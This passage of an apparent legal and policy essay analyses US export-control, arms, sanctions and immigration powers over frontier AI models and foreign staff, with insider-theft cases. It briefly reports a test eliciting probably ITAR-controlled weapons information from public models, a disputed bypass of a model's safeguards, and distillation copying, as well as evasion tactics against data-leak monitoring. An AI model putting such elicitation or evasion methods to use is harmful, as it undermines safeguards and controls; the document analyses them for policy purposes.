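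Fable worked similarly. A customer in Canada sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, while the model stayed on the servers. If running an encryption program remotely does not export it, it is hard to see why running a language model remotely would.

Applying export controls to foreign users inside the United States faces a further obstacle, because the deemed-export rule requires a release of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, so the possibility that a user could learn how Fable works does not count as one. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A company can therefore give a foreign national in California a complete copy of a program in that form without making a deemed export. Fable users receive far less than such a copy, from which a skilled engineer could reconstruct something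 like the source code.

BIS limited each opinion to its facts, and Anthropic's differ from those of the 2009 case. The customers in that case supplied their own data and the provider could not see which applications they ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, generates the answers and monitors for misuse. BIS may also change its position. But Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties for something that BIS's published guidance appeared to allow. The three opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, and Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry had relied on them.

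### The government's best replies

One reply is that the cloud opinions were wrong, or at least badly suited to AI. Export Law Blog's 2014 post *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* argued that a foreign customer uses cloud software exactly as if it were installed on his own hard drive. This matters more with a model that can write exploits, because a working exploit is equally useful to an attacker whichever server produced it. The argument is persuasive as policy but has a problem as a reading of the current rules, because the EAR control transfers of items, and a service is not a transfer just because it is as dangerous as one.

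The government could also argue that access eventually gives away what the weights contain, through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a trained model a massive number of questions and uses the answers to train a second model to imitate it. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities from its models this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that sharing object code is not a release even though the recipient could laboriously reverse engineer it, so giving someone access to a model should not be a release just because they could distill it. The comparison is good but incomplete, because the exemption for object code applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it sends no form of the model's code at all.

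Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it could justify limiting query volume or acting against the particular accounts doing it. But it does not show that a lawyer in Canada who asks Fable to summarize a contract has received Anthropic's technology.

The strongest reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Under ECRA, technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that if a model explains to a user in Moscow how to build hacking software that is on the control list, the explanation may meet that definition. The explanation has certainly left the country, so this argument doesn't depend on whether access to a model is a release. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions could need a license, and it would be strange if Anthropic could send them without one because a model had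 written them.

In its 2014 opinion, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" before concluding, in the same sentence, that there was no export of software. Companies that rely on the opinion tend to quote only the part about software.

The theory does not fully support the June order, though. The letter named two models but no particular outputs, and it identified no controlled item that the outputs would help someone make or use. Nearly all of a general-purpose model's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Most of the dangerous answers did not yet exist when Lutnick signed the letter, so a ban on all access restricts only the potential to receive them, and BIS says that such potential is not a release.

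To justify a total ban, the government has to argue that nobody can reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly enough, blocking all foreign access might have been the only way to stop the illegal exports. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's public safeguards, but Mythos went only to selected organizations, where diversion was easier to police.

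Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted to deal with the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. That position would be easier to defend, but it would have required a narrower letter.

### Does the exclusion for published software help?

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published software. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way for the company to avoid the controls.

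I think the argument that the exclusion applies is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion is for software that people can copy and share freely. Anyone could open a Fable account, but nobody could get a copy of the model. Open-weight models fit the exclusion far better. Mythos 5 does not fit it at all, since Anthropic gave access only to organizations it had chosen.

The exclusion may cover some outputs. If Fable explains a vulnerability described on a public website, the information is already published. That argument would not cover a new exploit that the model devised for one user.

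Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using the emerging-technology power on anything described in a provision of the emergency economic powers law that protects "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argues that the models and their outputs qualify. Books and films are familiar examples, and chatbot text is arguably closer to them than to machine parts. But this limit applies only to controls under section 4817, so it would not defeat an order based on the military-intelligence rule alone.

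### Employees who handle the weights

The government's case is much stronger when applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who copies the weights receives what makes the model work, not just its answers. If she is a foreign person in the United States, and weights are technology, that is a deemed export. The cloud opinions do not protect the company here. The 2011 opinion covered foreign administrators' access to customers' content, whereas the weights belong to Anthropic. The Export Compliance Training Institute notes that access to other controlled software or technology could still require a license.

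The government would probably win on whether weights count as technology or object code, because BIS classified them as technology in 2025, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay also favor that view. Anthropic could still argue that weights resemble object code, since a computer can execute them but people cannot read them in any ordinary sense. If the law treated them as object code, giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, although emailing them to Toronto would still be an ordinary export.

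That still doesn't justify barring the entire foreign workforce. Many laboratory employees use models only through an internal chat window or programming interface, and legally they are much closer to customers than to the engineers who copy weights.

The cited powers also have to cover each person the order restricts. Section 744.22 would most plausibly support a license requirement for an employee with access to model weights and credible links to a listed country's military intelligence service. It offers much weaker support for requiring a license for a Canadian colleague in the same job. On the two grounds Lutnick gave, the June order therefore had a solid legal basis for only a fairly small group of people, whom the government never tried to identify.

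### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

The AI Diffusion Rule, the government's one attempt to control models through a published rule, was narrower than the June letter. For models, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled only the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" and did not require a license for foreigners to use a hosted model.

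When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said in a press release that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, that November to decide whether the press release was a rule. BIS had not repealed the text, so the control list still contained an entry for model weights on June 12, 2026, but Lutnick did not rely on it. Reviving a rule that his department had denounced would have been awkward, and the rule would not have applied to ordinary users anyway.

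The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would add "remote access" to ECRA as a category separate from exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The category would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then regulate that access, and would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations.

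The bill would probably have given Lutnick much of the legal authority he lacked in June. Its text applies to any foreign person, although one sponsor told the House that it was aimed at users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would even cover a foreign employee in San Francisco using a model on servers in another state.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. In August 2026 the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

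During the House debate, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it (Congressional Record, 2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority. It is some evidence of that, but I would not give it much weight, and much less than I would give BIS's own opinions. Legislators often pass bills to clarify a power that an agency may already have, and a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

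The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dealt with part of the problem without waiting for the Senate. Its November 2026 rule covers chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

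The rule's design counts somewhat against the June theory. If remote use of American technology were already an export, BIS could have required licenses for the rental itself. Instead, it attached the condition to the chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", so they mainly risk losing future supplies of chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014 but does not entirely overturn it.

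The rule is not an admission that the June order was unlawful, because it concerns chips in foreign data centers and an agency can use a narrow power without giving up a broader one. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS used the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deals involving remote access, so the bureau may be preparing to read its existing powers more broadly. Kessler did not seem to think he had overreached. In July he warned the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against developers that stayed outside the process in the June executive order.

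Commerce could make a future control easier to defend without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category on the control list, 0Y521, to publish the technical characteristics of the models it is worried about. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered. That would fix the secrecy and the focus on a single company, but it would not make prompting a model count as an export.

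## Which other laws could restrict who works on frontier AI?

Arms export law and immigration law are the most likely alternatives to the powers Lutnick used in June 2026. The State Department could declare a model a military item and require a license before foreign employees work on it. Immigration officials could keep researchers out of the country without regulating the model. The President's emergency economic powers are broad, but their exemption for information makes them risky to use on AI. The laws on secret patents, defense production and nuclear data cover only small parts of a laboratory's work.

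The government has applied several of these laws to AI, mainly to control investment, collect reports and refuse visas, but it has not publicly used any of them to bar a laboratory's foreign staff from a frontier model.

### The Arms Export Control Act

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the President designate the "defense articles and defense services" that form the United States Munitions List. The State Department administers the list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A company needs a license to export anything on the list, or to release related technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

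The US Munitions List has no entry for general-purpose AI models, but the State Department could add one through Category XXI, which can cover "any article not enumerated" elsewhere on the list. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the director of a single State Department office makes that decision. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* sets the test, which is whether the article has a "critical military or intelligence advantage", given what it can do and how other countries control it. The department issues a determination number to the company concerned, usually the original manufacturer, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Data Element, Other Changes to Foreign Trade Regulations Proposed*. For a laboratory, this would work much like an is-informed letter.

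Mythos 5 would have been a plausible candidate because of its hacking abilities. ITAR would also have given the government a better basis for restricting remote use. The Commerce Department's rules mostly don't cover services, but ITAR controls "defense services", which include helping a foreign person operate or use a defense article, "whether in the United States or abroad", according to the text reprinted by Lexaris. If a model were a defense article, hosting it for a Canadian customer or a British employee might well count as a defense service.

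The main obstacle is that the designation would restrict much more than who can work on the model. ITAR continues to apply to a defense article after someone builds it into another product, so a bank's customer-service tool running on the model could become subject to arms regulations. The company would have to register with the State Department and get some form of approval for foreign customers. This might be tolerable for a model that only a few organizations use, but it would effectively end the foreign market for a public chatbot.

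The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that ITAR governs weapons systems, targeting algorithms and military hardware from identifiable defense contractors, and so did not apply to Anthropic's models. That fairly describes most of the list, but Category XXI covers items that the rest of the list does not. The act also bars courts from reviewing designations made "in regulations issued under this section", though a company could argue that a determination sent to it alone is not a regulation.

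Allies would probably fare better than they did under Lutnick's letter. Since December 2023 the act has directed the President to exempt defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom from licensing once their controls are comparable. The exemption covers only people and organizations that both governments approve, and it excludes some items.

### When a model's answer is military data

A laboratory can face ITAR restrictions even if its model is not on the munitions list. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data to include information required to design, develop or produce a defense article. This applies whether the information was written by an engineer or generated by a model.

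The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models produce such information by asking models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. It worked with a specialist who had classified items for the State Department. Every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category of weapons, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the test does not show that the information would work.

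Staff access to internal models is the bigger concern, because these models may be more capable than public versions and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign employee gets controlled technical data from such a model, the laboratory may have made an unlicensed export. Training data can cause the same problem. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset may itself be technical data if it reflects the performance of weapons on the munitions list.

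ITAR also has narrower exclusions than the Commerce rules. Published information counts as "public domain" only if it came out through listed channels, such as bookstores, libraries and open conferences. A model's answer to one user is not a publication, and a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. ITAR's fundamental research exclusion covers accredited American universities, while the Commerce version also covers companies.

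### The policy of denial for Chinese nationals

A laboratory could apply for a license for most foreign employees but should expect a refusal for Chinese nationals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2022) sets a policy of denying licenses for defense articles and services to China, Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Russia and several other countries have their own entries with limited exceptions.

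The policy toward China dates from 1989, when President George H. W. Bush suspended arms export licenses after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Congress continued the suspension in the foreign relations authorization act for 1990 and 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

Because ITAR counts every citizenship a foreign person has ever held, the policy can also affect people who are no longer Chinese citizens.

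A laboratory can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will be ordinary commercial technology or ITAR technical data. Just Security's essay on vetting foreign staff concludes that laboratories may have to keep some Chinese nationals out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations, but don't need to keep them away from models in general. That is a sensible reading of the current rules, but it would no longer hold if the government put the model itself on the munitions list.

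### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50*.

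That wording could cover a foreign customer's contract with an AI company, and perhaps a foreign employee's. Sanctions can cover services, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes. The Treasury can also put a named person on its sanctions list, after which American companies generally cannot employ or pay that person.

The government has used or proposed to use the act on AI in three ways that are relevant here:

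- Treasury rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in certain Chinese AI companies.
- In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. Steptoe's *AI and National Security Law* (2024) lists these measures among the AI rules then under way.
- A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts employment agreements that give certain people access to large collections of sensitive personal data on Americans. It is not specific to AI, but laboratories may hold such data.

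The Justice Department rule shows how an emergency power can restrict a company's hiring. It applies to people who live in China, Russia and four other countries, or who work for those countries' governments or companies. It generally treats anyone in the United States as an American, whatever their passport, unless the department designates them individually. The rule would therefore cover a contractor in Shanghai but usually not a Chinese engineer working in San Francisco. The June letter restricted people by nationality and would have excluded both.

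### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the President regulate "informational materials". Legion LegalTech invoked this exemption against the June order. Congress added it in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, as the court explained in *Kalantari v. NITV Inc* (OpenJurist), and widened it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

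In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok. Two federal judges relied on these exemptions to block the Commerce Department's restrictions, finding that the restrictions probably regulated informational materials. The developer of a chatbot that mostly produces text could raise a similar defense.

The government would have two good replies. The Treasury has long read the exemption as protecting only material that already exists, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. The Justice Department's data rule repeats the exemption but, as the eCFR's *Information or informational materials* shows, defines the exempt material as expressive only, excluding technical or functional data. Model weights fit the description of functional data quite well. A court might therefore uphold an IEEPA order restricting access to weights but strike down one that stops people from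 asking a chatbot to summarize a contract.

The exemption doesn't cover exports controlled under two sections of the old export statute. Congress repealed both sections in August 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act, but left the references to them in IEEPA. The government could argue that the new statute takes their place. A company would answer that Congress could have updated the references but didn't.

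### Executive Order 13873

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in May 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that foreign adversaries supply or control. The department has since used it against Russia's Kaspersky antivirus software and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor basis for the June restrictions because it was designed to target imports. Anthropic's models are American products, and the government was worried about who would receive them.

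The order might still affect a laboratory's staff indirectly. It covers technology "designed" or "developed" by people subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, and under the department's regulations those people include a Chinese citizen who has neither US citizenship nor a green card. On a very aggressive reading, the order would cover a model that such engineers helped build in California. The department rejected that result in its 2025 rule on cars, which says that employees' citizenship alone does not bring a product under the ban, so it would have to explain why AI should be treated differently.

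### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing the invention might harm national security. Defense agencies review selected applications, and the patent office issues a secrecy order at their request. The inventor then cannot disclose the invention without permission. In peacetime, an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and face a fine or up to two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation for losses caused by an order.

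A secrecy order applies to inventors of any nationality, but it can affect foreign colleagues in particular because ITAR's definition of technical data includes information covered by an invention secrecy order. If a laboratory applied to patent a training method and received an order, sharing the method with a colleague on a work visa could also require an arms export license. If the colleague were Chinese, the policy of denying such licenses would apply.

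But the act is of little use for restricting a workforce, because its orders depend on someone filing a patent application. Laboratories can keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, so the government may have no application on which to place an order. The act also gives the government no general power to order a company to stop its staff from using a model.

### The Defense Production Act

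Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to make industry supply the military. The Act lets the President require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them periodically.

For AI, the government used a different part of the act, which lets it collect information about industry. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on very large training runs, including who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. The order did not restrict foreign staff. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

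Someone could argue that the power to allocate services lets the President reserve a powerful model for approved users. But to control distribution in the civilian market, he must find that a material is scarce and critical and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. It is hard to call a model scarce when its developer can serve millions of people, although the computing power it needs may be scarce.

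The act's review of foreign investment is more likely to affect who does the work. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can impose security conditions before it clears a deal, and has sometimes required that only US citizens handle certain products or services. A laboratory that took money from a foreign state fund could face such a condition, but only if the committee has power to review the transaction.

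### Restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear law is the clearest example of controlling knowledge wherever it arises. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data on

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons,
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, or
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information in these categories is secret unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. It is called "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. On the government's reading, this applies even if a private scientist works out the information without access to official secrets. People need a security clearance to receive it, which normally excludes foreign nationals.

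Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an authorized official to decide that the information is secret. It also applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. A method that Anthropic's researchers invent with company money does not usually meet that condition, but work under a classified government contract can. The munitions list automatically covers classified articles.

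Some AI output can already count as restricted data. If a model worked out a new detail of a nuclear weapon's design, its answer could be restricted data as soon as the model produced it, and so could a laboratory's records of the test that led to it. A laboratory running such tests would have reason to use cleared staff and involve the Energy Department.

The definition does not cover training methods or general-purpose model weights, because they are not data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material. Arguing that weights contain any secret design they can produce would stretch the statute a long way, and could extend it to a model trained only on physics textbooks. Congress would have to pass a new law to make frontier AI research secret from the moment it is created.

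### The Energy Department's Part 810 rules

Civil nuclear work mostly takes place in the open, and foreign nationals take part in it. The Energy Department controls transfers of nuclear technology through rules known as Part 810, which also cover sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules set different conditions for different countries:

- **Countries on a published list**, including most close allies, have general authorization for most technology, so a company can share it without applying.
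- **Other countries, including China**, usually need specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement.
- **Foreign employees at licensed American nuclear plants** can qualify for general authorization even if their country is not on the list, if they pass the plant's access screening and sign a confidentiality agreement.

*When Export Controls Meet IP* (Cooley and Andersen, 2026) explains that the controls also apply when a foreign licensee passes American reactor technology to a third country. Westinghouse sued under them to stop two Korean companies from transferring reactor designs that it said were derived from its own. The court dismissed the case because the rules gave Westinghouse no right to enforce them itself.

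Part 810 could apply to an AI laboratory that trained a model on controlled reactor designs and let foreign staff work with them. It could not cover frontier AI in general without new legislation, because the underlying power concerns the production of special nuclear material. Part 810 is more moderate in design than the June letter because its list of countries is public and screened employees have a way to keep working.

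### Immigration law

Immigration law gives the government three main ways to exclude a researcher, even when no technology law would stop her from using the model.

**Individual refusal.** The Immigration and Nationality Act makes a person inadmissible if an official has reasonable ground to believe that she is coming to break export law on "goods, technology, or sensitive information". This ground is weak if the planned research needs no export license, and the official has to suspect the particular person. Consular officers can also send applications in sensitive fields to Washington for a security check. A long check can make someone lose a job even if she eventually gets the visa.

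**Entry bans.** Section 212(f) of the same act lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court read this power very broadly in *Trump v. Hawaii* in 2018. In 2020, Trump used it in Proclamation 10043 to bar Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which puts civilian technology to military use. The proclamation applies to people seeking student and exchange visas, including AI researchers.

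**Conditions on work visas.** In September 2025 Trump used section 212(f) to require a $100,000 payment with new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The measure was about jobs and wages, not security, but it made hiring from abroad more expensive for laboratories. Employers filing for these visas must also make the export-control certification described earlier.

Officials can also revoke visas after people arrive, which can make them deportable. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those studying in critical fields. Within weeks President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Both statements could affect where researchers choose to work.

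These powers leave a large gap because they control a person's location but not her access to technology. A researcher refused a visa can join the same company's London office or use its hosted model from Toronto, unless export law stops her. Entry bans also generally do little about foreign nationals already in the country, and they do not apply to US citizens. These powers are therefore better at reducing future hiring than at securing a particular model.

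### How the powers compare

| Law | Whom it reaches | Speed | Secrecy | Fit with frontier AI | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act and ITAR | Foreign persons in the US and abroad | Fast through Category XXI | Can begin with notice to one company | Good for military outputs; heavy for a public model | Covers military AI and some outputs; no known listing of a general-purpose model |
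| IEEPA | Foreign nationals with an interest in the property | Fast once there is an emergency | Orders usually public; evidence can be classified | Better for weights than for chatbot answers | Investment rules in force; cloud reporting proposed |
| Executive Order 13873 | Suppliers linked to foreign adversaries | Usually months | Decisions mostly public | Poor, because it targets foreign technology | No known use on a US laboratory's staff |
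| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants and those who know the invention | Months after filing | High | Poor if methods stay trade secrets | No known order on a frontier model |
| Defense Production Act | US companies; foreign investors | Fast for contracts; slower for investment reviews | Mixed | Poor for staff, except through deal conditions | Reporting order of 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Restricted data | Anyone with nuclear weapons data | Immediate | Very high | Only nuclear outputs and data | No general use on AI research |
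| Part 810 | Foreign recipients of civil nuclear technology | Slow if specific approval is needed | Rules public; applications confidential | Only nuclear work | No general use on AI research |
| Visa refusal | One applicant | Days to many months | High; reasons often brief | Good for stopping arrival, poor for remote access | Applied to researchers in sensitive fields |
| Entry ban | A whole class of foreigners | Can be immediate | Proclamation public | Broad and only loosely tied to AI risk | Covers some Chinese researchers |

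## Would excluding foreign nationals make frontier AI research more secure?

Excluding foreign nationals would probably make it harder for a foreign government to steal research through one of its own citizens inside a laboratory. It would do much less to stop theft by citizens and green-card holders, hackers who break in from outside, or competitors who copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions. The loss of talent would be large, because most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.

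On this evidence, barring every foreign employee from a frontier model is a bad trade-off. Restricting the few jobs in which one person acting alone could steal the weights is easier to defend, but nationality is a crude way to choose who gets those jobs.

### The case for exclusion

Lutnick gave almost no reasons for barring Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, but there is a serious argument for such a rule. Most security measures keep outsiders out, but an engineer on a training team needs access to the weights or the training methods to do her job. She can memorize a method, or copy a file and leave the original in place, so the company may not notice the copying for months.

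Foreign governments can also influence their own citizens in ways they can't influence most other people, such as by offering a career at home or threatening relatives who still live there. China's talent programs offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge back from abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer.

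A case from outside AI shows how strong family ties can be. Yuanjun Tang, a Tiananmen Square protester who had lived in New York since 2002, admitted spending five years spying on fellow Chinese dissidents for Beijing. He told the judge that he had betrayed his ideology so that he could visit China and see his parents again, according to *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US* (Neumeister, 2026). A background check in 2017, the year before his spying is known to have begun, would have found a long public record of opposing the Chinese government. This is the best argument against relying on individual vetting, which can find existing ties but can't predict what someone will do if a parent falls ill.

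The damage may also be permanent. Once a foreign government has copied the weights, nobody can recall them or stop it from passing them on. But a company that wrongly excludes an engineer can let her back in, as Anthropic did after two weeks. If a theft could do so much more harm than a mistaken exclusion, a government might reasonably accept many such mistakes to prevent one theft. It can also check nationality much faster than it can investigate thousands of people.

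How much a theft would matter depends partly on how far ahead the victim is. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets for their government, but argues that China is already so close behind that copying would gain it little. That argument is fair for an ordinary chatbot, but less reassuring for a model with unusual hacking abilities, which could do a lot of harm in the months before everyone else caught up.

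### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how an insider can get files out of a large AI company. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, he began taking confidential material in May 2022. He copied it into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged file transfers and had a system to prevent data leaks, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

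Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office, which made it look as if he was in California. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, searched its records and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

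The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, then expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The government had pointed to his application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he wrote that his product would help China match international computing power, and to Zhisuan's plans to sell to state agencies.

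The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google*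 (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

A nationality rule might have stopped Ding, depending on his immigration status. The U.S. Department of Justice described him in 2024 as a Chinese national living in Newark, California, which fits either a work visa holder or a green card holder. A rule against foreign persons would have covered him if he had a work visa, but not if he had a green card.

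Google also had chances to stop him that had nothing to do with his citizenship, and better monitoring would have caught an American doing the same thing. He had a second employer, spent five months in China in the middle of the thefts, and kept the files in an account on Google's own cloud service. Google didn't find his first upload until nineteen months after he made it.

### Three defendants with three immigration statuses

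In February 2026 a grand jury charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. The defendants are two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammad Khosravi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, some of the material went to Iran.

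Google's systems had flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity by August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She and Khosravi then allegedly spent months photographing computer screens, which avoided the file transfers that companies monitor. The night before the couple flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen. These are allegations, and the law presumes all three defendants innocent.

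Ynetnews' *Ex-Google employees charged with passing confidential security data to Iran* reports that all three defendants are Iranian citizens, but Samaneh Ghandali is also a US citizen, Khosravi is a permanent resident and Soroor Ghandali was on a student visa. The deemed export rule treats only Soroor as a foreign person. A ban on foreign persons would therefore not have excluded Samaneh and Khosravi, the couple who allegedly photographed the screens.

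The two Google cases have four defendants, and such a ban would have covered one or two of them, depending on Ding's status. Four people are far too few to give a rate, and prosecutors do not choose their cases at random. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. If he was right, court records overstate the share of theft that has a Chinese connection. They also omit any foreign agent skilled enough to avoid being caught, the kind the government has most reason to fear.

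The cases show that "foreign person" is a poor measure of someone's ties to another country. The term excludes green-card holders, who may still have parents abroad. People without foreign citizenship can also be recruited. In September 2026 a court sentenced Thomas Pauken, an American who had lived and worked in China, to two years in prison for acting as a foreign government's agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026). The government could try to cover more people with foreign ties by excluding permanent residents and naturalized citizens too, but it would need a different legal basis and would shut out many more people.

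### Thefts that need no foreign employee

Hackers can steal research without working at the laboratory. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A ban on foreign staff might help slightly against such attacks by reducing the number of accounts worth breaking into, but removing the same number of Americans' accounts would help just as much.

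Distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, requires only ordinary user accounts. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. Barring foreign employees would not affect it, though barring foreign customers might if the developer could identify them. The June order stopped distillation of Fable 5 only because Anthropic shut the model off for everyone.

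Even for insider theft, the benefit depends on how intelligence services recruit. If each foreign employee carries the same small risk, removing half of them halves their combined risk. But if a foreign service can run only a few agents in an industry and has plenty of candidates, it can recruit from those who remain, and the number of agents may hardly change.

Excluding foreign nationals would probably make frontier AI research somewhat more secure, because it would remove the people whom a foreign intelligence service can pressure most easily. The service would have to work harder to recruit someone and would fail more often. The gain would come mainly from the handful of people who can copy the weights, and would be small for the much larger number who can only prompt the models and so have no file to steal.

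### How many researchers would a ban affect?

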